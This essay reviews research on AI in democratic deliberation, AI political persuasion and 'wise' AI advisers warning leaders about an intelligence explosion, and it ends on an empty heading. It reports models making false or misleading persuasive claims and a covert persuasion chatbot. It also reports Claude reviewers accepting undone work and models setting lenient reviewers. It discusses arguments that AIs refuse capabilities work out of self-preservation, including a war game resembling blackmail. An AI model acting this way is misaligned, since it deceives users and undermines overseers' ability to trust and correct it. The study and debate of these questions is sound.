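In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a system for finding wording that people who disagree would all accept. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can reach legitimate agreement by reasoning together on fair terms.

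Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question of public policy. A language model drafts several group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to pick one. The members write criticisms of the chosen draft, and the system then revises it.

In experiments by Tessler and colleagues with more than 5,700 people, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The margin is narrow, but an AI that only equals a human mediator can serve thousands of groups at once. Group members' positions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly that mirrored the British population.

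In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) examine a range of such projects and doubt that they do much for democracy. They don't object in principle to AI summaries of public comments. Governments already invite more comments than officials can read, and accurate summaries would make it easier to listen. But they worry about accuracy. When researchers used language models to summarise comments sent to an American government agency, the models often subtly changed the meaning. Models also tend to pick up common points and miss those made by only one or two people. For example, a summary of two thousand responses about the flood plain might accurately report the demand for houses but omit a farmer's account that their parents saw the water reach the church.

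Writing a consensus statement is more ambitious than summarising, and Lazar and Manuali object to it more strongly. People may approve a statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement. The participants had also volunteered for a friendly exercise in which nothing was at stake. Lazar and Manuali argue that real politics has plenty of possible compromises, and that people fail to agree because their interests conflict.

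The losing side also needs a reason to accept the outcome. In a majority vote, someone who saw the count knows why she lost. With a language model, nobody can inspect how it arrived at its wording, and a slightly different run might have produced another statement. The Habermas Machine has less of this problem than some similar systems, since its voting rule is explicit and members judge the statements themselves. But the rule counts predicted votes, so a member who dislikes the winning statement would still have to trust the predictions.

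Lazar and Manuali object most deeply to AI systems that predict how a person would vote and then vote for her. Even a perfect prediction would treat her opinions as fixed, when democratic argument matters partly because she might change her mind after meeting people who see things differently. She would also get no practice at being a citizen. They would therefore keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to improve the informal public conversation around those decisions.

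This seems right about proxy voters but only partly right about the Habermas Machine, whose members write, read and criticise. But they do so through a machine and never have to deal with each other. That could matter, because agreeing on an issue doesn't necessarily mean respecting one's opponents. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's political attitudes but had weaker and less consistent effects on their goodwill towards the other side.

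Other results are more encouraging. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument, and less hostile to those who held it, when they believed an AI had written it. Ballot's team found the opposite with Covid. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations about housing, immigration and the economy left people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but conversations designed to make them more confident did not work. People who are less sure of their views may find it easier to live together, but some of them presumably lost confidence in views that were correct.

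### What makes AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, so the experiment measured persuasion regardless of whether the AI was right. The typical setup moved opinion 9.4 points more than in a control group. Conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, was about 41% more persuasive than a short written message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

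Having AI learn about each person and tailor its message, which many people have feared, made it less than half a point more persuasive. Models trained with ten times the computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive. The way developers finished a model's training mattered even more, and two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also gave the models eight different strategies. The most persuasive was to offer lots of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Other strategies included telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experience, which some campaigners favour. Some of the psychological techniques did worse than the plain instruction. On average, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3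 points of opinion change.

The models that made more claims also made less accurate ones. Across the experiment, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers asked a newer version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and strategy had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

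Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, but this doesn't show that false claims made the models more persuasive. A model that has to produce twenty-five claims in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones. After controlling for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the inaccurate ones helped. They also told one model to make up facts, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

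The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had a chatbot always send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, matching a version of GPT-4o. Anyone with a decent laptop could run something similar, whatever rules the large companies adopt.

American experiments have also found that AI can persuade voters. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, six-minute conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.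 Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive tenth, and hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

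| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual did reliably better than the AI. Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them argue with the AI, reread their own conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. They made more claims afterwards, but the improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

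The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each one, while the AI produced nearly 300 words at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI apparently won because it could write so much. The result is therefore less eerie than "AI beats world champions" suggests, and less likely to carry over to a speech or a doorstep conversation, where nobody can deliver 300 words in an instant.

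The AI's advantage did extend to money. In a final experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked with the AI gave about 21p more.

Most of these effects wore off. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who could be reached, and the humans' effect had vanished. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. By contrast, the effect on conspiracy believers in the 2024 study had not faded after two months. Perhaps people remember why a theory fails, while everyday conversation and news pull their opinions about policy back to where they were, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

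### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants expected an argument, unlike people who use a chatbot to plan dinner. One fear about AI is that a company could quietly use an assistant people already trust to change their views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service to test whether this would work.

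They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and let them get used to the service for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally, while the others had an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of those with the ordinary assistant had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

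The eight covert weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the one open conversation by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how spread out opinions are. A shift of 0.36 would take somebody from the middle of the range to about the 64th percentile, and a shift of 0.034 to about the 51st. Treated as a ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation was worth 21 percentage points and the covert campaign one, which may have been chance. On these figures, a campaign that got 5% of voters into an open conversation would achieve as much as one that worked covertly on all of them. (For comparison, a review that the researchers cite puts the average effect of conversations about conspiracy theories at 0.45.)

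The covert campaign failed partly because the subject seldom came up. The team had chosen basic income because it fits into conversations about work and money, and they added economic news and suggested topics when the first weeks went slowly, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07. That is still only a fifth of what the open conversation achieved, since a passing remark of some fifty words persuades less than a sustained argument.

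People also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In a related experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people warned of a model's political bias were less persuaded by it. Such warnings can protect people from a dishonest chatbot, but they equally weaken an honest one's attempts to correct a mistake.

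Velez and colleagues used a restrained instruction and did not retrain the model to persuade, so a determined company might persuade people more effectively. Its chatbot would have to argue harder or more often, which would make the effort easier to detect, since auditors can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and compare the answers. The experiment also provides little evidence about a chatbot's default political influence, which is present in every answer without anyone having to plan it, or about AI built to keep its followers.

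### Does the truth have an advantage?

If both sides of an argument have equally good AI, there is a respectable case that the truth will win. A true claim usually has more evidence behind it, and a liar has to keep inventing his. If AI makes arguments almost effortless to produce, the quality of the evidence should decide. But a liar can make up whatever evidence would be most convincing, while an honest advocate is limited to the evidence that exists.

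*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the 2024 experiment. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were classed as false in fact-checking.

A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects was well within the range of chance. Restoring the safeguards barely changed the results. People rated the pro-conspiracy AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the AI arguing against the theory. If the two effects simply added up, someone who heard both sides would end up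 believing about what they did at the start.

This fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found in their contest with the debaters. People can't check a dozen statistics in the middle of a chat, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

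Debunking conspiracy theories was more effective than promoting them in some respects. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. The effect of the lies was also easy to reverse. After the pro-conspiracy conversations, a second conversation rebutted the false claims and left belief about six points lower than it had been before the first conversation. But the researchers had just told these people that the first AI had misled them, and people who lie don't usually admit it before someone rebuts them.

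The fourth study also asked people to draft a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the proportion willing to post in favour of it by 24 percentage points and raised the proportion willing to post against it by 22. Hearing the case for the theory had much smaller effects, even though it changed private belief about as much. Perhaps people are more careful about what they say in public, where a mistake could hurt their reputation. If real posting works the same way, falsehoods would spread less easily than we would expect from people's private beliefs. Forethought's high-honesty equilibrium relies on roughly this mechanism, which would be weaker among people whose friends already believe the theory.

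Developers can also make models less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the pro-conspiracy effect to 4.6 points and left the anti-conspiracy effect at 11.0. This was partly because the model, while gathering accurate facts, sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it had been told to promote. The remaining 4.6 points came mostly from true statements arranged to mislead, which are hard for fact-checkers to flag. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies, and people who talked with it believed the theory less afterward, whichever side it was told to argue.

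The three other models in that study were willing to argue for conspiracies. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most, by 23 points, yet had the smallest share of false claims, at 41%, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Three models are far too few to prove anything, but making more false claims doesn't seem to have made them more convincing.

An advantage that depends on developers' choices is worth having but fragile. As the 2025 experiment showed, people who want to deceive can tune a small open model themselves. Even if honest people have the best models, an adequate one may be enough for deceivers, since persuasion seems to depend mainly on how many claims a model can produce.

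Costello and colleagues tested each side separately, but research on how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do has put both sides in front of the same judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having each model write several arguments and use the most convincing one. This is the best evidence that people judge more accurately when both advocates are more persuasive. But the conditions were unusually favorable. Unlike in an argument over immigration, the answer was in a text, the judges had no stake in it, and software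 marked which quotations were genuine.

### What a decisive experiment would look like

A better test would combine the two designs. It would use questions with definite answers that few participants know, and for some of them the true answer should be the one that sounds like a conspiracy theory. Otherwise an AI could do well just by sounding respectable. Obscure historical disputes would be suitable, and they would avoid leaving participants with false beliefs about vaccines.

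Each participant would state a probability, then hear from an AI arguing for the true answer, an AI arguing for the false one, both in the same conversation, or neither. The group that heard neither could use a search engine. Both advocates would run on the same model and be allowed to lie, and each could reply to the other. Half of the participants who heard both would also have a tool that traces claims to their sources, like the one Forethought proposes, to test whether people need such a tool to favor the true answer. Brier scores would measure accuracy on the same day and six months later. The researchers would need around 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation.

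They would then repeat the experiment with weaker and stronger models, because the trend matters more than any single result. If people who hear both sides become more accurate as the models improve, there is good reason to expect more capable AI to make the public better informed. If their accuracy doesn't change, the outcome will depend on who can afford to talk to more people. If it falls, an honest side would lose ground even with equally good AI.

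Even if the truth clearly won, the result would apply only to people who listened to both advocates. After the eight weeks in California, Florida and South Dakota, we can't assume that people will. A second stage would have to put both advocates on people's phones for several months, without paying them to use either, and record which one they open.

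## AI advisers that warn leaders off dangerous decisions

Better-informed voters can do little about a decision that a few people make quickly. Company heads and ministers may soon have to decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors with little human control, which could start an intelligence explosion. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber imagines these leaders dropping the plan after AI advisers they trust tell them it is too dangerous.

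### From a warning to a halt

Goldhaber's argument has three conditions. People must have AI advisers they trust. The advisers must deserve that trust by having good epistemics, which he defines roughly as consistently using reliable methods to find the truth and avoiding self-deception. Different advisers, and the people they advise, must also share enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. Goldhaber concludes that if these conditions hold, the advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion if and only if it was dangerous, and humanity could coordinate in response.

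He leaves open whether the advisers would want to halt the development of superintelligence, and he strongly opposes building them to promote a particular policy. If a developer decides the adviser's answer in advance, nobody learns anything from hearing it.

The common ground matters because leaders already get warnings. The computer engineer Wei Dai makes a similar proposal in his essay *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. One reader of the essay pointed out that plenty of people already see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't get the world to coordinate.

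Goldhaber describes two ways shared advice might do that. In one, everybody has a truthful adviser, and many people learn that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled explosion. Each adviser reasons that almost everyone will reach the same conclusion, since almost everyone has an equally good adviser. People who had kept their doubts to themselves realise that they belong to a large majority and speak up, which encourages others. Goldhaber expects this to have more influence than a poll or a petition.

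In the other story, a country that fears a rival's AI project has a reason to sabotage it before the rival gains a decisive lead, and a misread move could start a war, much as in Wagner's story of the Flash Crash War. Governments are less likely to misread one another if all their AI advisers explain the situation accurately and each government knows that the others are hearing the same thing. The advisers could also suggest hardware and institutions for verifying an agreement.

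AI systems might have their own reasons to warn leaders against building more capable AI. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim argues that a model working on better AI is building its replacement rather than improving itself, and that the company will discard it once the replacement works. The legal scholar Peter Salib makes a similar argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), against the standard assumption that any AI able to improve itself would do so. Readers of Manheim's essay described war games in which AIs refused to do this work, including one where AIs with bad goals refused to build superintelligences because they did not expect to be able to control them. But people played the AIs, so the games mainly show what people think an AI would do.

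In another game, the AI refused to do further work until the company put people the AI trusted in power, which is much closer to blackmail than to advice. Wei Dai would rather AI systems use argument and planning to help people bring about a global pause than simply refuse to work. He adds that this could backfire if the systems have bad aims, because being better at strategy would make it easier for them to take over.

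### How the warning could fail

In a later essay, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber compares humanity to a ship on a river full of rocks, with a waterfall ahead. AI advisers are the ship's navigation system, and he describes three ways it could fail.

Developers could train their models to stop giving these warnings. Companies adjust their models partly by having people rate answers, which makes low-rated answers rarer, so a company that finds the warnings inconvenient can give them low ratings. One of Manheim's readers found it hard to imagine a laboratory doing anything else, because the best arguments for a pause might be hard for people to follow, the staff would badly want to continue, and managers would press researchers to remove the objections.

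Another reader, commenting on Wei Dai's essay, worried that this training would succeed and leave models unable to assess the risk accurately. That would be harder to detect than a lie, since the model would have no hidden opinion to find. Tests of epistemic virtue like Forethought's could detect a model that favours its own developer, but not one that plays down the danger from every developer's AI.

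Advisers could also flatter. Goldhaber compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health even when the patient would rather hear something else, and who also has duties to public health. If a minister had already decided to go ahead, an adviser without this sense of duty would presumably say the risks look manageable. Goldhaber's story of a truthful adviser for everybody assumes developers have largely solved this problem, but in the same essay he lists flattery among the reasons to doubt his plan will work.

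Finally, different groups could heed different advisers, which Goldhaber says would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating as long as the others cooperate too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. An example with invented numbers shows how an adviser could move a government from one game to the other. Two governments can each hold back or race, and each values the outcomes as follows.

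| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, having heard a warning | 3 | 2 |
| Race, having heard that it is safe | 5 | 2 |

Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average. If the government's adviser has warned it, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The government should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above two thirds. Two governments that trust the same adviser can both be that confident that the other will hold back.

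But if the rival's adviser says that racing is safe, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* to the rival, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*, so the rival will race. The first government can work this out, so it puts *p* at zero and races too, despite its own adviser's sound warning.

### Shared systems above the models

Goldhaber's remedy is to build what he calls meta-systems, which would sit above individual models and help settle disagreements between them. His examples are improved scientific institutions and structured debate. He also suggests that all AI advisers reason from a shared body of knowledge that people can inspect. If an American adviser and a Chinese one disagreed about the danger, each side could then find the claim behind the disagreement and argue about that.

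He thinks good epistemics will be easier to achieve in such systems than inside models. A model's internal workings are hard to read, but people can write and enforce rules for how models exchange evidence.

This seems a good response to fragmentation, but it does less about a fault that every model shares, and recent experience with AI systems checking one another is mixed. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes months of giving long, difficult tasks to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Separate copies of the model, acting as reviewers, assessed the work reasonably well in simple cases. In harder cases they sometimes accepted write-ups of work that the first copy had not done, occasionally even when the researcher had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. When a model set up its own reviewers,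 it sometimes gave them instructions that made their reviews more lenient.

Somebody would also have to run the shared body of knowledge, and governments would fight over who that should be. A rival government that suspects an American company of controlling the entries on AI risk has little reason to believe those entries.

### A wisdom explosion

Chris Leong wants to go further and replace the goal of an intelligence explosion. *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, his entry in Cotton-Barratt's competition, proposes a process in which gains in wisdom lead to further gains, as gains in AI capability would in an intelligence explosion. This could happen inside one AI system, but Leong would prefer a group of cooperating organisations in which people and AI advisers make each other wiser.

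He thinks this could work because wise people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which of their assumptions need questioning, so some wisdom makes it easier to acquire more. A group might not need much wisdom to start. It mainly has to avoid being so ideological that it can't correct its own mistakes.

Leong expects a wisdom explosion to be safer than an intelligence explosion because it would favour responsible people. He thinks reckless people care less about wisdom, and if they tried to build a wise AI, they would build their own poor judgement into it. If they got hold of one anyway, they might not know what to ask it, and might ignore its help in choosing questions. Or they might see how foolish they had been and hand it to someone more responsible. Leong also hopes that wisdom needs less computing power than other abilities, since the wisest people aren't always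 the cleverest. He admits that this became less plausible after OpenAI's o1 model gained a lot from using extra computing power while answering.

The problem is that nothing outside the loop has to confirm its progress. If an AI system makes a program faster, anyone can verify this by timing it. But a circle of people and advisers who grow steadily more confident in one another's judgement might be getting wiser or might be turning into the kind of closed group that Forethought compares to a cult, and the two would probably feel much the same from the inside. The idea still has supporters. *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduces David Dalrymple's research on AI systems that would increasingly design their own successors in order to cultivate wisdom.

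Leong's second entry, *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, compares four ways to build the advisers and gives ratings that he calls "hot-takes".

| Approach | What developers would do | Main weakness, according to Leong |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Train a separate model on each of several people thought to be wise | Good data is scarce, and the wisest people may refuse |
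| Direct | Train one model on human examples and ratings of wise answers | The model may learn to please or manipulate the raters |
| Principled | Work out what wisdom is, then build a model that follows the principles | Probably impossible in the time available |
| Scattergun | Have a model pick relevant sayings and anecdotes from a fixed set | Disconnected advice, with little help in applying it |

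Leong favours imitation, largely because people can check it. If a model predicts that an admiral would advise waiting, someone can ask the admiral. Finding out whether waiting is wise may take years and cost a great deal. Seeing the imitated advisers disagree would also make users less likely to trust any one blindly. Each adviser would also keep a consistent outlook. Warren Buffett may give wise advice on getting rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual life, but an average of the two could be useless for both.

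The admiral can confirm only that the imitation of her is accurate. Someone still has to decide whether she is wise, particularly about an intelligence explosion, which no living person has experienced. Leong expects imitated people to cope with new situations because real people can invent new principles when they need them. He also points out that the direct approach depends on subjective choices too, only less visibly. Both points are fair, but they don't help a government choose whom the AI should imitate.

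### The case for advisers that show their working

*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* starts from the view that wisdom is a form of intuition. It uses the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The essay likens wisdom to AlphaGo's policy network, which instantly suggested promising moves but could not provide reasons for them, and careful reasoning to the part of the program that searched through the possible continuations.

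It favors a "Peter Singer AI", named after the philosopher known for following common moral beliefs to their conclusions, over a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights might be excellent but impossible to check. People would supply the moral intuitions and use the AI to work out what follows from them. They might let AI act without explaining itself, but only much later, once they were very confident in it. Leong commented that his own position was "the exact opposite".

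For the job Goldhaber has in mind, the essay has the stronger argument here, because a prime minister who has to abandon an enormous project will want reasons, and will need them again to persuade the rival government. But AlphaGo's search depended on the policy network to select which moves to examine, because there were far too many continuations to examine them all. An adviser that reasons openly about an intelligence explosion also has to choose which few of countless possibilities to consider. That choice may matter more than any later step in its argument, and it is the hardest part to justify.

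### Why wisdom may come last

Wei Dai doubts that the advisers will be good enough in time. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he argued that a good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. More recently he has argued that the way companies train AI will leave such questions until last.

His reason is the way models now improve. A developer has a model attempt a problem many times. A program called a verifier checks each attempt, for instance by running the code or testing whether every step of a proof is valid. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes this as using computing power to find good data, with hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. Tillman (2026), in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, thinks long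 reasoning trained this way has probably sped up AI progress in general.

A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has an 86% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts (1 − 0.998^1000). Training can use that success, but a government deciding whether to build on a flood plain gets only one attempt.

The same essay estimates that a person takes in around 200 million words or word fragments before adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. Wei Dai argues that AI makes up for learning inefficiently by using enormous amounts of data and feedback. It can therefore become superhuman at games, mathematics and programming while lagging in philosophy, long-range strategy and social sciences such as economics, where neither is available in such amounts.

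He adds manipulation to the list of skills that improve quickly. A user's approval is quick and easy to collect, so training can make an adviser better at sounding wise long before it makes the adviser any wiser. In his experience, AI has hardly improved at judging whether a paper's conclusions are reasonable, which ought to be a good test. He would like to give it a paper from a field he doesn't know, have it think hard, and trust its answer, but he still can't.

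Wei Dai described a further problem to Goldhaber. AI may be able to reason well where data is scarce only if it learns as efficiently as people do. But an AI system that learned that efficiently would be far more capable at everything, so work on wise advisers might cause the intelligence explosion that the advisers were supposed to warn about.

Goldhaber accepted most of this. He replied that good epistemics would need a change in how AI learns, a large investment in data and feedback on hard-to-check reasoning, or elaborate systems built around existing models to improve their judgement. He likes the second idea but had no examples ready. The third is his meta-systems again, which he thinks carry less risk of making the models themselves more capable. He also expects skill at strategy to improve along with AI in general, but he thinks shared trust won't come by default because people have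 to build it through auditing and new institutions.

### What happened in 2026

Progress in mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, largely fit Wei Dai's argument. Redwood Research found in April that on work no program can check, the Claude models often seemed to barely try, and that AI was improving faster at making its work look good than at doing the work. The Redwood researcher thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems he saw on his own tasks would shrink greatly within a year, but that similar problems would very likely persist where human experts disagree.

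Forecasting doesn't fit the argument so neatly. It depends on judgement and messy evidence, and the answers arrive late, yet AI roughly caught up with the best human forecasters during the year. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes forecasting from philosophy in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* because forecasts can eventually be checked. He says that researchers can find substitutes for missing evidence about the future, such as shorter-range or older predictions. In ethics they never get such evidence, and a growing consensus among philosophers doesn't prove them right.

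So AI may become good at strategy after forecasting, and at philosophy some way later. Wei Dai himself thinks high-level strategy may be significantly easier to train than philosophy, because its target is clearer and a model can start with simpler planning and build up. The warning about an intelligence explosion needs some of each, because it rests on a forecast with no precedent, about a subject on which forecasters have done badly, and on a view of how much risk is acceptable.

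An AI may not need much wisdom to give this warning. One of Wei Dai's readers imagined asking a future model whether to slow down. The model might answer that the people who know most about the danger disagree dramatically, so anyone unwilling to gamble on who is right should slow down. Any sensible model could give that answer. This is the best reply to Wei Dai, at least for this one decision, though a leader who has already ignored the same argument from human experts would need a reason to trust the model more.

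### Judging an adviser wiser than oneself

That reason is hard to give. One adviser might reason well about everything, while another reasons well wherever its developers could check and says whatever sounds convincing about the rest. If both get 95% of checkable questions right, a leader could ask ten thousand such questions and be no closer to knowing which adviser she has.

Experience may even teach her the wrong lesson. Suppose the good adviser correctly warns her that each of five steps has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. If she ignores the warnings, there is a 59% chance that nothing goes wrong (0.9^5), and she will probably conclude that the adviser is too cautious. If she heeds them, she never finds out whether the danger was real.

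Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* He thinks people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers could therefore grade AI systems slightly better than themselves, those systems could grade the next generation, and so on, in what he calls an escalating ladder. Graders would judge the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. He admits that graders might at some point be unable to recognise work better than their own, and that equally skilled Kantians and utilitarians might never converge. In an interview for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

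Adelstein also describes Carl Shulman's plan for developers to train several AI systems to follow different rules of reasoning, for example giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test which rules work best on questions with known answers, then use those rules on questions without known answers. This at least tests methods of reasoning instead of single answers. But the best rules for physics may not suit ethics, and a model could apply good rules perfectly to mistaken assumptions. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter replied that people needn't rely on test scores alone, because they can reason carefully about how the two kinds of question differ. However, they would have to do that reasoning themselves or trust an AI system to do it.

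Handing the problem to other AI systems could produce false confidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents asked to assess whether the next model is safe could give a badly misleading answer without intending sabotage, because the assessment depends on several tasks that are hard to check. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that before people hand over such work, AI systems need to have good epistemics even where feedback is poor or absent.

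Carlsmith thinks advanced AI will probably be able to do good philosophy, but that getting it to do so in ways people would endorse is harder. His main example is manipulation. A very capable adviser might know that a leader will agree if it explains the matter one way and refuse if it explains it another. If it asks her which explanation is fair, the way it words that question could also influence her answer.

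She might still rely more on warnings than on encouragement. If she wrongly waits six months, she can still go ahead afterwards, but she may be unable to undo a wrong decision to go ahead. Losing six months can look very harmful in a race, but this difference remains, so an adviser's warnings deserve some weight even if it hasn't been proven wise.

If Manheim is right that models have reasons to avoid being replaced, an AI adviser might warn against building a successor whether or not the successor was dangerous. People already look for self-interest in human warnings. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause in June 2026, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A leader could test for this bias by asking the adviser to assess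 both a successor that would replace it and an equally powerful system that would run alongside it, then comparing how dangerous it says each would be.

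## A long period of reflection before irreversible choices

Some choices may be irreversible, such as how to divide other star systems or which constitution a superhuman AI should enforce permanently. By contrast, a leader who wrongly delays a new AI system can change her mind six months later. Some philosophers and AI theorists think humanity should first make itself safe and then, with AI's help, work out what is worth wanting. They disagree about who would do the thinking, how long it would take and whether it would end in agreement.

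### Predicting what humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what a superintelligent AI should aim at if its makers don't trust their own moral views. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not his *volition*, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

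Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone alive. An AI would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had matured together. It would then act where those wishes agree. It would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%.

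The AI's prediction of what people would want may be uncertain, their wishes may contradict themselves, or the result may be too strange to explain to people today. Under Yudkowsky's rules, as these problems grow, the AI's power to steer people towards an outcome weakens much faster than its power to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's remote descendants will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could follow. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the AI should fail visibly and do no harm.

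Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting program that would mainly find out what humanity would prefer to run instead. His later restatement, *What I Think, If Not Why*, describes combining the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole species, the states people might reach once their principles and judgements no longer conflict.

If an AI predicts what people would conclude after reflection, no living person does the reflecting, so nobody can check the answer by having followed the argument. Yudkowsky says we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition when that person has heard the case and still disagrees. He thinks different precautions apply to AI. Those precautions would have to be very good, because people who hated the result would have only the AI's prediction that they would one day approve of it.

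### Ten thousand years of argument

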